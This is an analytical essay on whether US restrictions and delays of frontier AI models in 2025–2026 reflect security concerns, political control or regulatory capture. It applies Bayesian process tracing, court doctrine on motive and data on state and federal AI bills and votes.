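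Platformer mentions the fear that officials will block "woke" models and compares such a regime to "Brendan Carr's Federal Communications Commission, but for AI". Carr chairs the commission, which licenses American broadcasters. In September 2025 he publicly threatened action over a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Within hours ABC suspended Kimmel's show for several days, although no one had revoked a licence. Platformer's comparison is a forecast, but the Kimmel episode shows how an official with licensing power can get results by threats alone.

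More documented acts support this fear than the others. In February 2026, Trump publicly ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and, in the same post, accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. Because he stated both the order and the grievance himself, the evidence doesn't depend on a witness's account of a private meeting.

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. The White House asked the company to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that the company made these changes before going ahead and that Altman did not say what they were. They may all have been safeguards against hacking, or some may have affected the model's political answers. The changes count as documented because Altman acknowledged them, but the public cannot check whether they had anything to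 do with speech unless their content is disclosed.

The OpenAI case also counts against the punishment theory. OpenAI had no quarrel with the administration like Anthropic's, and Altman had appeared at the White House with Trump the day after the inauguration. If officials were delaying models to punish companies, they had little reason to delay OpenAI's. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos returned on a limited basis even though the dispute with the Pentagon continued. A security review would treat the administration's friends and enemies roughly alike, but so would an administration that wanted every company to get used to asking for permission.

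Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised the delays on economic grounds. "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market," he told Axios. His objection holds even if every official was sincere, because companies cannot plan products around rules they have not seen.

### Regulatory capture

In the remaining version, companies gain. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. A rule can matter a lot to a few large companies, so they hire lobbyists and follow every draft, while the millions of customers who each lose a little hardly notice. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found that these tended to be looser where railways faced less competition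 from trucking and farmers had more use for trucks.

In AI, the fixed costs of compliance would give large companies an advantage. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, a company that spends billions on computing can easily afford it, while a start-up with $50 million in the bank may give up. The large company can then look responsible by supporting a law that reduces its competition.

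Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such laws attract honest supporters. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists supplied the moral case, and politicians could satisfy both groups without mentioning the bootleggers. The two groups did not have to conspire. In AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and a laboratory that wants fewer rivals would be the bootlegger, but one company, or even one person, could be both.

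Regulatory capture is a third explanation, separate from political control. The officials who pass the law may sincerely fear hackers and never gain influence over speech or political rivals. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Stigler assumed that politicians get votes and money in return for favorable regulation. But a politician who takes a donation to protect OpenAI from competition has a different aim from one who wants to decide what ChatGPT says about him.

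Sacks has made this charge repeatedly. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Vice President Vance had suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In August 2026, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator that Amodei and Altman both supported. The regulator would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers police themselves. In September 2026 Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

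Anthropic's defenders say it is sincere. A columnist at Semafor with long experience of corporate spin judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", although Fortune (2025) notes that his firm had invested in it. But even a sincere campaign can, on Yandle's account, produce a law that protects the campaigner.

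Altman's reply deals with that problem more directly. He told Weiss that rules which hurt small competitors would be a real mistake, and that safety rules should affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others". A computing threshold does roughly this. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model never reaches it, so the usual argument about fixed costs would apply instead to a company trying to become the next OpenAI, the competitor OpenAI has most reason to fear. Howard made the same point about licensing, which requires a newcomer to get permission just when it is about to catch up.

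There is some documentary evidence of close ties between government and people with a stake in AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, used a little-known staffing law to bring in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Both men had ties to a nonprofit that received money from a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff Matheny hired went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. The hiring is documented, but regulatory capture is only one possible explanation for it. An investor who was worried about AI early on might well have funded both a company that promised to be careful and a nonprofit that studied the danger. Matheny also left the White House in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when there was little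 market to protect.

The charge can also be made against Sacks. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence in government, accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive AI investments. An industry can capture a government to prevent rules as well as to obtain them, so a preference for light regulation does not prove independence from the companies.

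On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can avoid the expense of a race while customers keep paying. Several chief executives who said similar things in the same week could have coordinated, or they could have been reacting to the same alarming news.

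The suit also complicates Sacks's advice to the laboratories. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why they need the government's permission to slow down. One company can legally slow down whenever it likes, but it would lose ground to the rest. If they all agree to slow down, they risk breaking antitrust law, which is presumably why Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A laboratory would therefore have a good legal reason to ask Washington for a rule whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or wanted a cartel.

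Anthropic's recent losses are also a problem for the capture theory. Sacks named the company as the chief schemer, yet in 2026 it lost its federal customers and had to withdraw its two best models. Anthropic may have hoped for a different sort of regulation, and a later Congress may still provide it, but so far the company has been among the main losers.

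## What evidence could tell the explanations apart

Officials' motives are easier to judge from when they acted, whom they exempted and how much of their reasoning they were willing to publish than from a restriction's effects, which are a poor guide.

### Why motives are hard to observe

An official's claim that a restriction is about security is weak evidence of the real motive. An official who fears hackers will make that claim, but so will one who wants leverage over AI companies, because admitting that aim would lose them votes and might lose them a lawsuit.

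In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman recommend treating as evidence only the fact that a particular person made such a statement. The researcher then asks how likely that person was to make it under each explanation. In their example, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had warned the public that the money was running out. The adviser would probably say this if it were true. But if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress, the adviser would have a good reason to tell the same story.

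By this rule, a statement is most useful when it is awkward for the person making it. A private memo in which an official concedes that a model is no more dangerous than competing models, but recommends delaying it anyway, would be far more informative than press releases about national security.

Secrecy makes the explanations harder to tell apart because the public can't know whether a classified file contains a frightening test result or little of concern. The same official may also have both motives, worrying about the security of power stations and enjoying her influence over chief executives.

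### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If officials who care about security would publish their rules 60% of the time and officials who want control would do so 20% of the time, publication has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of security. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours control.

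To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds that seemed right beforehand:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

How strongly evidence supports an explanation depends on which rival it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder where police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against A, because a stranger is unlikely to have had it. If the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, the glove is much weaker evidence, because the spouse could have taken it to frame A.

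Bipartisan support is evidence of sincere security concern only if the rival explanation makes such support less likely. Suppose a security bill would attract both parties 70% of the time if legislators were sincerely worried. If instead one party wants to control speech at the other's expense, the other party should resist, and the chance of a bipartisan vote might be only 30%. The ratio of the two chances is then about 2.3, so the vote is some evidence of sincere concern. But incumbents of both parties may want control, and they would be just as willing to vote for the bill together. In that case the chance of a bipartisan vote might also be 70%, so the ratio is 1 and the vote is no evidence at all. Someone who finds the two versions of political control equally plausible should average 30% and 70%, which gives 50% and a ratio of 1.4.

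These percentages are invented, but the vote is weak evidence for any similar choice of numbers.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of a fairly pure version of each explanation. Real governments will rarely match either column all the way down.

| Question | If the aim is shared security | If the aim is political control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a restriction? | A test result, attack or leak shortly beforehand | A quarrel with a company, unwelcome criticism or an approaching election |
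| Does it track capability or viewpoint? | It covers every model with a dangerous ability, whatever the model's politics | It catches weaker models with unwelcome answers, or spares stronger ones with agreeable answers |
| Are friends and critics treated alike? | Yes, if their models are about equally dangerous | Critics wait longer or get harsher terms |
| Are the criteria published? | Yes, except for details that would help attackers or let companies train for the test | No, or they are vague enough to justify any decision |
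| Does government keep the access it denies the public? | Yes, for defensive work, and the gap closes as the danger passes | Yes, for all sorts of work, with no end date |
| Are open-weight models covered? | Yes, once they are as dangerous as restricted models, if a limit is enforceable | Yes, even when they are weak, if the aim is to limit the public; perhaps not, if the aim is leverage over companies |
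| Can courts review it? | Yes, if necessary with a judge reading the secret evidence in private | Officials avoid making any formal decision that a company could challenge |
| Does it outlast a change of party? | Yes, while the danger lasts, because the new officials see the same evidence | It lapses or acquires new targets, unless both parties want control |

The rows about viewpoint and about friends and critics should be the most informative, because the two explanations lead to opposite predictions there. The best comparison would pair two models of nearly equal ability, one from a company that had praised the president and one from a company that had sued him. If officials held back only the second, explaining the difference by security would require an unlucky coincidence. Such pairs are rare, however, and outsiders may not know how dangerous either model is.

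How a government agency uses a restricted model is better evidence than whether it has access. An agency that has to protect hospitals from a new kind of attack needs the strongest model available, even if it looks hypocritical to use a model that it keeps from everyone else. Using the model to repair software fits the security explanation, but using it to look through journalists' records would not.

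An exemption for open-weight models is also weak evidence on its own, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1. It could have innocent reasons, but it would also suit officials who care more about influencing a few large companies than about restricting the public.

It takes years to see whether restrictions outlast the government that introduced them, and even then the result can mislead. A new president might keep the old one's testing rules because the danger is real or because the rules are convenient. It would be stronger evidence of a security concern if the new government kept the rules but gave up some of its own discretion, for example by letting companies appeal.

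### Why published criteria matter

The reasoning behind the rows on criteria and court review appears in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about newspaper vending boxes. Lakewood, a Cleveland suburb, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for these boxes on public property and attach any conditions he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Plain Dealer sued without applying for a permit, and the court struck down the mayor's discretion.

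The court reasoned in part that without standards in the law, nobody could tell an honest refusal from censorship. The mayor had to state his reasons for refusing, but he could think of a respectable one after deciding. Published criteria therefore help honest officials as well as applicants, because officials can use them to show that an unpopular decision followed the rules.

The court also worried about newspapers that were never refused a permit. A paper that had to renew its permit every year might endorse the mayor, or criticize him less, to be safe. An AI developer that must return to the same office with each new model is in a similar position. Companies may already have done what they thought officials wanted, so the absence of refusals and complaints is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks.

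Lakewood asked the court to presume that its mayor would refuse permits only for reasons of health, safety or welfare. The court declined because the ordinance contained no such limit. It based its decision on the danger of the power and did not require proof that the mayor had ever abused it. People with good motives can draft rules badly, especially when they are in a hurry.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He dislikes formal approval systems such as the Food and Drug Administration's, but he thinks one created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. He also says the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons. If so, published procedures make abuse easier to detect but don't prevent it.

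Security concerns can also be a reason to oppose secrecy. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, Londoño asks how the public can know that a model is safe if nobody publishes its evaluation results. An official who wanted to reassure people would have a reason to release at least a summary, so the security explanation accounts less well for secret results than for secret test questions.

### How American courts infer motive

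Judges face the same difficulty when a government body gives a neutral reason for an act that someone says was discriminatory. The standard list of clues to motive comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 subsidised, racially integrated homes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black. The land was zoned for single-family houses, and in 1971 the village board voted 6–1 against rezoning it.

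The court held that a racially unequal effect was not enough to make the refusal unconstitutional. The developer had to show that discrimination was one of the board's motives, though it did not have to be the only one. An unequal effect could still be a starting point, and the court then listed other kinds of evidence:

- **Background.** A series of earlier official acts with an improper purpose makes another one easier to believe.
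- **Sequence of events.** It would have been "a far different case", the court wrote, if the village had always zoned the land for apartments and changed the zoning on learning of the developer's plans.
- **Departures from procedure.** Officials may have skipped a step that they normally take.
- **Departures in substance.** The considerations that officials usually find important may have pointed strongly towards the opposite decision. The court cited an earlier case in which a city refused to allow dense housing on a site surrounded by it, although the city's current and former planning directors saw no zoning reason to refuse.
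- **Statements.** Minutes, reports and remarks made at the time can all help. Courts seldom call officials to testify about their motives, and legal privilege often prevents it.

The developer lost on the constitutional claim. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959 and had set its policy on where to put apartments before the proposal. The planning commission had held two extra hearings, partly to accommodate the developer, and officials' recorded statements were almost entirely about zoning.

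The case shows how hard it is to use departures from normal procedure as evidence. Nobody had asked the village's planner for an opinion. The court found this "curious" but gave it little weight, because the developer had not shown what part the planner normally played. Governments have restricted so few AI models that there may not yet be a normal procedure to compare against. The best substitute is probably the agency's procedure for other dangerous technologies, or whatever officials had promised the company beforehand.

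The list was written for racial discrimination, and the Supreme Court (2026) still cited the case in that context in *Louisiana v. Callais*, but the same reasoning applies to other hidden motives. A restriction imposed the day after a chief executive insults the president is suspicious for the same reason as a sudden change in zoning. The court also noted that fair decisions in comparable cases do not excuse one discriminatory act, so a government that treats nine AI companies properly could still be punishing the tenth.

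A good motive and a bad one can sometimes produce nearly the same act. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in electoral map disputes in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024). Where race and party loyalty are closely correlated, a map drawn to help a party can look just like one drawn to separate voters by race. Challengers can distinguish the two by producing the map that legislators would have drawn if they had sincerely wanted only the partisan advantage. Similarly, if the companies that criticise the government also build the most dangerous models, a security rule will fall mostly on critics. One test is to write down the rule that someone worried only about hacking would have chosen, and then look for restrictions in the real rule that this person would not have needed.

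Under *Alexander*, courts also presume that the legislature acted in good faith, so they start with the odds in the government's favour. A finding of no improper motive may therefore mean only that the challenger did not overcome the presumption.

Even proof that officials had other reasons may not be enough to show that their stated reason was a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Commerce had gone looking for an agency that would make the request. The opinion, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Dept. of Commerce v. New York* (2019), accepts that an agency will typically have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. This case was unusual because the only stated reason appeared to be contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote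 that judges were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", Courthouse News reported. A commentator at SCOTUSblog still expected courts to keep tolerating some pretext if it was plausible. The lack of a finding of pretext is therefore fairly weak evidence that officials were sincere, although such a finding is strong evidence about their motives.

### A worked example

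Suppose a legislature passes a restriction with votes from both parties shortly after a documented security incident, and the agency in charge keeps its criteria secret. Someone with no initial opinion would start with odds of 1 to 1 between the security and control explanations. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance if the aim is security | Chance if the aim is control | Likelihood ratio | Odds for security so far |
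|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan vote | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Documented security trigger | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Secret criteria | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 |

The evidence from the secret criteria exactly cancels the evidence from the security trigger. This leaves odds of 1.4 to 1 in favor of the security explanation, or a probability of about 58% (1.4 divided by 2.4).

That is a very small change from 50%. Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people cannot reliably judge differences in their own confidence smaller than about one decibel, or odds of 5 to 4. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. The three observations together come to about 1.5 decibels. Reaching 30 would take ten independent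 observations as strong as the security trigger, all favoring the same explanation.

When the evidence is this weak, the starting odds matter a lot, and two people who agree about every row of the table could still disagree about the restriction. Someone who distrusts the government and starts at 3 to 1 against the security explanation would end up giving it a probability of about 32%, while someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour would end up at about 81%.

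Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary, but the numbers still help two people find where they disagree. If one thinks honest officials would almost never keep their criteria secret and the other thinks they usually would, the two can argue about that instead of about whether the government is trustworthy.

### When one observation depends on another

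Multiplying the three ratios is valid only if the observations are independent, and often they are not. After a serious attack, legislators of both parties will probably vote for a restriction whatever they privately want, because voting against it would look reckless. The chance of a bipartisan vote after an attack might be 90% under the security explanation and 80% under the control explanation. That would lower the vote's ratio from 1.4 to about 1.1, and the final probability of the security explanation from 58% to 53%.

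Dependence can also have the opposite effect. If the incident involved a new hacking method, honest officials have more reason than usual to keep their test secret. The chance of secret criteria under the security explanation might rise from 40% to 60%, which makes secrecy less suspicious. The final figure is about 68% with that change alone and about 63% with both changes.

Repeated testimony raises the same problem when the witnesses may share a source. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher a story that had appeared in a newspaper seven months earlier, and who may have read it there. If ten senators from both parties say that a model is dangerous after attending the same classified briefing, they are closer to one witness than to ten, and the value of their testimony depends heavily on who gave the briefing.

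### Mixed motives

The 58% figure also depends on the assumption that exactly one of the two explanations, security or control, is true. Leaving out other explanations, such as regulatory capture, makes both look more probable than they should. Leaving out mixed motives is probably the worse mistake, because they are common.

Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mixture of motives as a separate explanation. For presidents who break their promises on economic policy, they distinguish five cases, from acting almost entirely in the voters' interest to acting almost entirely for personal gain, with three blends in between. The boundaries between the cases are vague, but using them is better than ignoring the blends.

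The result of the worked example changes if we add a third explanation, that the government wants security and control about equally. Suppose such a government would respond to a real incident as readily as one that wanted only security, and attract bipartisan votes as easily, but would keep its criteria secret as often as one that wanted only control. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the same illustrative numbers give a probability of 27% for security alone, 19% for control alone and 54% for both. The evidence that had seemed to favour security slightly now favours a government with both motives.

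Courts have a practical test for a government with mixed motives. Under *Arlington Heights*, if a challenger proves that an improper purpose played some part in a decision, the government has to show that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. If it can, the decision stands. The Supreme Court used the same approach that day in *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle*, in which a teacher said he had lost his job for speaking to a radio station. That case is closer to the position of an AI company that says the government is punishing it for criticism.

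Different parts of one restriction may have different explanations. Officials might have ordered a six-month delay for a dangerous model, when they would have delayed it for only one month if they had not disliked the company that built it. In that case, the first month was a security measure and the other five were a punishment.

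## Bills, votes and debates in legislatures

American legislators of both parties largely agree that AI carries risks and needs some rules. They tend to split along party lines when a bill calls for strong regulation, imposes costs on established businesses or involves an older dispute, such as the one over racial discrimination. Few of their recorded votes concern frontier models, so most of the evidence for this pattern comes from bills on subjects like hiring software and facial recognition.

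### State votes from 2019 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected more than 1,700 votes that state legislators cast in 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. They compared these with votes on all subjects, using a party unity score, which measures how far the two parties vote as opposing blocs:

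party unity = |(Democrats' yes share − no share) − (Republicans' yes share − no share)| ÷ 2

The score is 0 when the parties vote alike and 1 when every Democrat votes against every Republican. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans vote yes, it is 0.3. (The formula in the article's own footnote takes the absolute value of each party's margin before subtracting, which would give a perfect party-line vote a score of 0. That is presumably a misprint.)

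Party unity on AI votes was low at first but rose faster than on other subjects, and by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. Parinandi and colleagues say they have no strong theory of why this happened. The trend is based on about eight roll calls a year, so one or two bitter fights could have moved the average a good deal.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support consumer protection bills on AI, with a 99.8% chance of voting yes compared with 84%. Two coders read each bill and put it in this category if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. The researchers found no clear party difference on the remaining bills, which mostly promoted economic development. These included Utah's 2020 plan for universities and companies to work together on AI.

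Even the 84% is high, because bills that reach a final vote usually pass. States enacted only 27 of the 181 AI bills in the database for 2018 to 2022, and a legislator who dislikes a bill can often stop it in committee without voting against it on the floor. Legislators may therefore have disagreed more than the recorded votes show.

None of these votes concerned frontier models. They took place before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics, and a law against biased insurance pricing has little in common with one that requires testing models for hacking ability. But the coders' definition of consumer protection would probably have covered a frontier safety bill, since such a bill guards the public against misuse. That is a weak reason to expect Republicans to be somewhat less supportive of one.

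### What makes an AI bill partisan

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. About 2% responded (129 offices in 44 states). Republicans were 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators, and those who responded were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Of those who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than an easily solved problem. However, the sample included only about 43 Democrats, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the parties.

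There was less agreement on what government should do. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor formal regulation (67% to 38%), and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Democrats were also much more worried about government use of AI. About half thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

The researchers then examined four cases of AI regulation that states had enacted. The Illinois case covers two votes, two years apart.

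| State and year | What the measure required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to records on software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI analyses a job interview video | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on the race and ethnicity of applicants when AI screens them | A small bloc of Republicans against |
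| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their own systems for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition in policing and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues attribute the differences to four possible triggers of polarisation. The first is how sponsors define the problem. Idaho's bill began partly as a measure against racial bias, which opponents said did not exist. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, switched to arguing that nobody could "see inside the black box", and legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Nobody voted against the bill after those changes.

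Legislators' support can also depend on the policy tool. Illinois Republicans accepted a rule that employers must tell applicants about AI, but some objected to a 2021 bill that required employers to file statistics with the state. The bill had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but some of his colleagues still considered it a burden on small businesses.

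Another trigger is who takes part in the debate. At the hearings on Colorado's insurance bill, ten insurance associations opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics were present. A year later, six academics gave evidence on a facial recognition bill, all in favour of limits. Only two witnesses opposed that bill, and Republicans were split on it.

The last trigger is a bill's policy area. Parties already have fixed positions on policing, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, so they found it harder to take their usual sides. Sponsors look for the policy area where their bill will meet the least resistance, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

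A frontier AI bill avoids some of these triggers but not others. Hackers and biological weapons do not divide the parties as racial discrimination does, and Republicans readily accept a large role for government in national security. But the power to block a product is much stronger than a requirement to notify job applicants, and AI companies now lobby with far more skill than they did in 2022. The study also covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict killed a bill.

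### Why the counts of bipartisan bills disagree

More recent figures on bipartisan support for state AI legislation seem to contradict each other. *How different states are approaching AI*, a Brookings Institution analysis (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), counted 260 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025 by 27 June. Democrats introduced 173 and Republicans 84, and only 3 were bipartisan. By contrast, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press (Brennen, 2026), found that nearly a third of enacted AI laws had sponsors from both parties.

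| What was counted | Share with sponsors from both parties |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced in 2025, to 27 June (Dawson and colleagues) | 1% |
| Laws enacted in 2025, primary sponsors only (Brennen) | 11% |
| Laws enacted in 2025, all sponsors (Brennen) | 32% |
| Laws enacted in 2026, to 1 July, primary sponsors only (Brennen) | 7% |
| Laws enacted in 2026, to 1 July, all sponsors (Brennen) | 31% |

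Much of the gap comes from which sponsors are counted. Suppose a Democrat introduces a bill on deepfakes and a Republican adds her name two months later. The bill is Democratic if only the person who introduced it counts, but bipartisan if all sponsors do. Brennen's figures fall by about two thirds or more when he counts only primary sponsors.

The rest probably comes from comparing bills with laws. A bill that both parties like is more likely to pass, and a bill that is clearly going to pass attracts legislators who want some of the credit. The two analyses also define an AI bill differently. Dawson and colleagues found 22 that had passed by late June 2025, whereas Brennen found 121 laws by 1 July. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a policy memo that argues against a sweeping federal override of state laws, counts 1,136 AI bills in 2025.

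The Brookings figure better shows who introduces AI legislation, while the other figure better shows how often members of the opposite party sponsor bills that become law. Neither measures how strongly legislators feel about the bills. The share of enacted laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but legislators in the two parties took up more of the same subjects. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar.

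### Frontier laws in the states

Frontier regulation has not spread in the same way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, came from Democratic-controlled states. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, while Connecticut adopted only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. Brennen describes this as slow progress in "blue" states.

Democrats had enough votes to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act without Republican help, so the fact that both became law doesn't show whether Republicans agreed with them. Determining that would require the votes by party, which Brennen's review does not include. If many Republicans voted yes, that would be better evidence of shared concern than any of the figures on sponsors, because those Republicans could have voted no without changing the outcome.

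Having fewer AI bills does not mean that Republican states are unconcerned. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found that states with many AI bills tended to be younger and richer as well as more Democratic, so staff and money may explain part of the difference. Some Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee wanted to act, but the White House pressured them not to.

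That pressure fits awkwardly with the shared-security explanation. The administration opposed state rules for frontier models while it was delaying the release of such models itself. An official worried only about hackers might reasonably prefer a single national standard to fifty different ones, but the federal government had published no standard to replace the state rules. An official who wanted to keep the decisions in Washington would also have opposed the state laws.

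### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

The most lopsided vote on AI in Congress was about whether states could regulate it. Republican senators had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and in July 2025 the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 (Denford et al.).

When the Senate votes almost unanimously, senators usually have different reasons for voting the same way. One may have wanted to protect state laws on child safety, another may have disliked any federal order to the states, and a third may have supported the moratorium until it was clearly going to lose. Dawson and colleagues, who expected the dispute to continue, note that several lawmakers had backed the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that pursued a similar aim without Congress by directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

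The vote is good evidence that hardly any senator was willing to be seen leaving AI unregulated for a decade. Only a few state laws cover frontier models, so the vote is poor evidence about them. It counts somewhat against the simplest version of regulatory capture, since large AI companies would have gained from the moratorium and almost every senator voted against it.

### Federal bills in 2026

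By September 2026 Congress had several proposals on frontier AI, most of them with sponsors from both parties.

| Sponsors | Main idea | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | A federal testing programme in the Energy Department | Introduced; sponsors were asking leaders for a vote |
| Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | A legal duty on developers to prevent catastrophic harm | In draft; talks had stalled |
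| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Published safety plans from large developers | Introduced; short of support |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) | A pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence | Planned |

None of these bills had become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in chambers that Democrats control.

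The proposal by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz looked the most likely to pass, since Thune leads the Senate's Republicans and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people following the talks thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

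Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the two sides had no agreement and that his committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The disagreements were mostly over how strong the rules should be and who would enforce them. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported the talks, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, did not take part in the negotiations. She opposed light regulation and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. She has since proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, which Law360's *House, Senate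 Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as comprehensive.

The House bill ran into trouble similar to that in Illinois, where legislators agreed about the risk but disagreed about how to address it. The bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates, although the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work on it with approval. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trahan defends placing AI safety work in the Commerce Department, rather than burying it in the national security agencies, because it would be "out in the open where the public can see it". She evidently took both the danger of AI and the risk of secrecy seriously.

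Republican leaders were a separate obstacle. Speaker Johnson would not hold a House vote before the election, and Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Leaders decide what reaches the floor, so a bill can have supporters in both parties and never get a vote. Counting only votes would miss that support.

Thune partly contradicted the president. He said of safeguards for frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Nine days later he told Kight, "I do think that the threats are real" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Disagreeing with his own party's president seven weeks before an election was awkward for Thune, so his remarks are better evidence of sincere concern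 than similar ones from a Democrat would be.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that swarms of AI agents breaking into public websites had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had written the bill before these incidents, which strengthened their argument for it.

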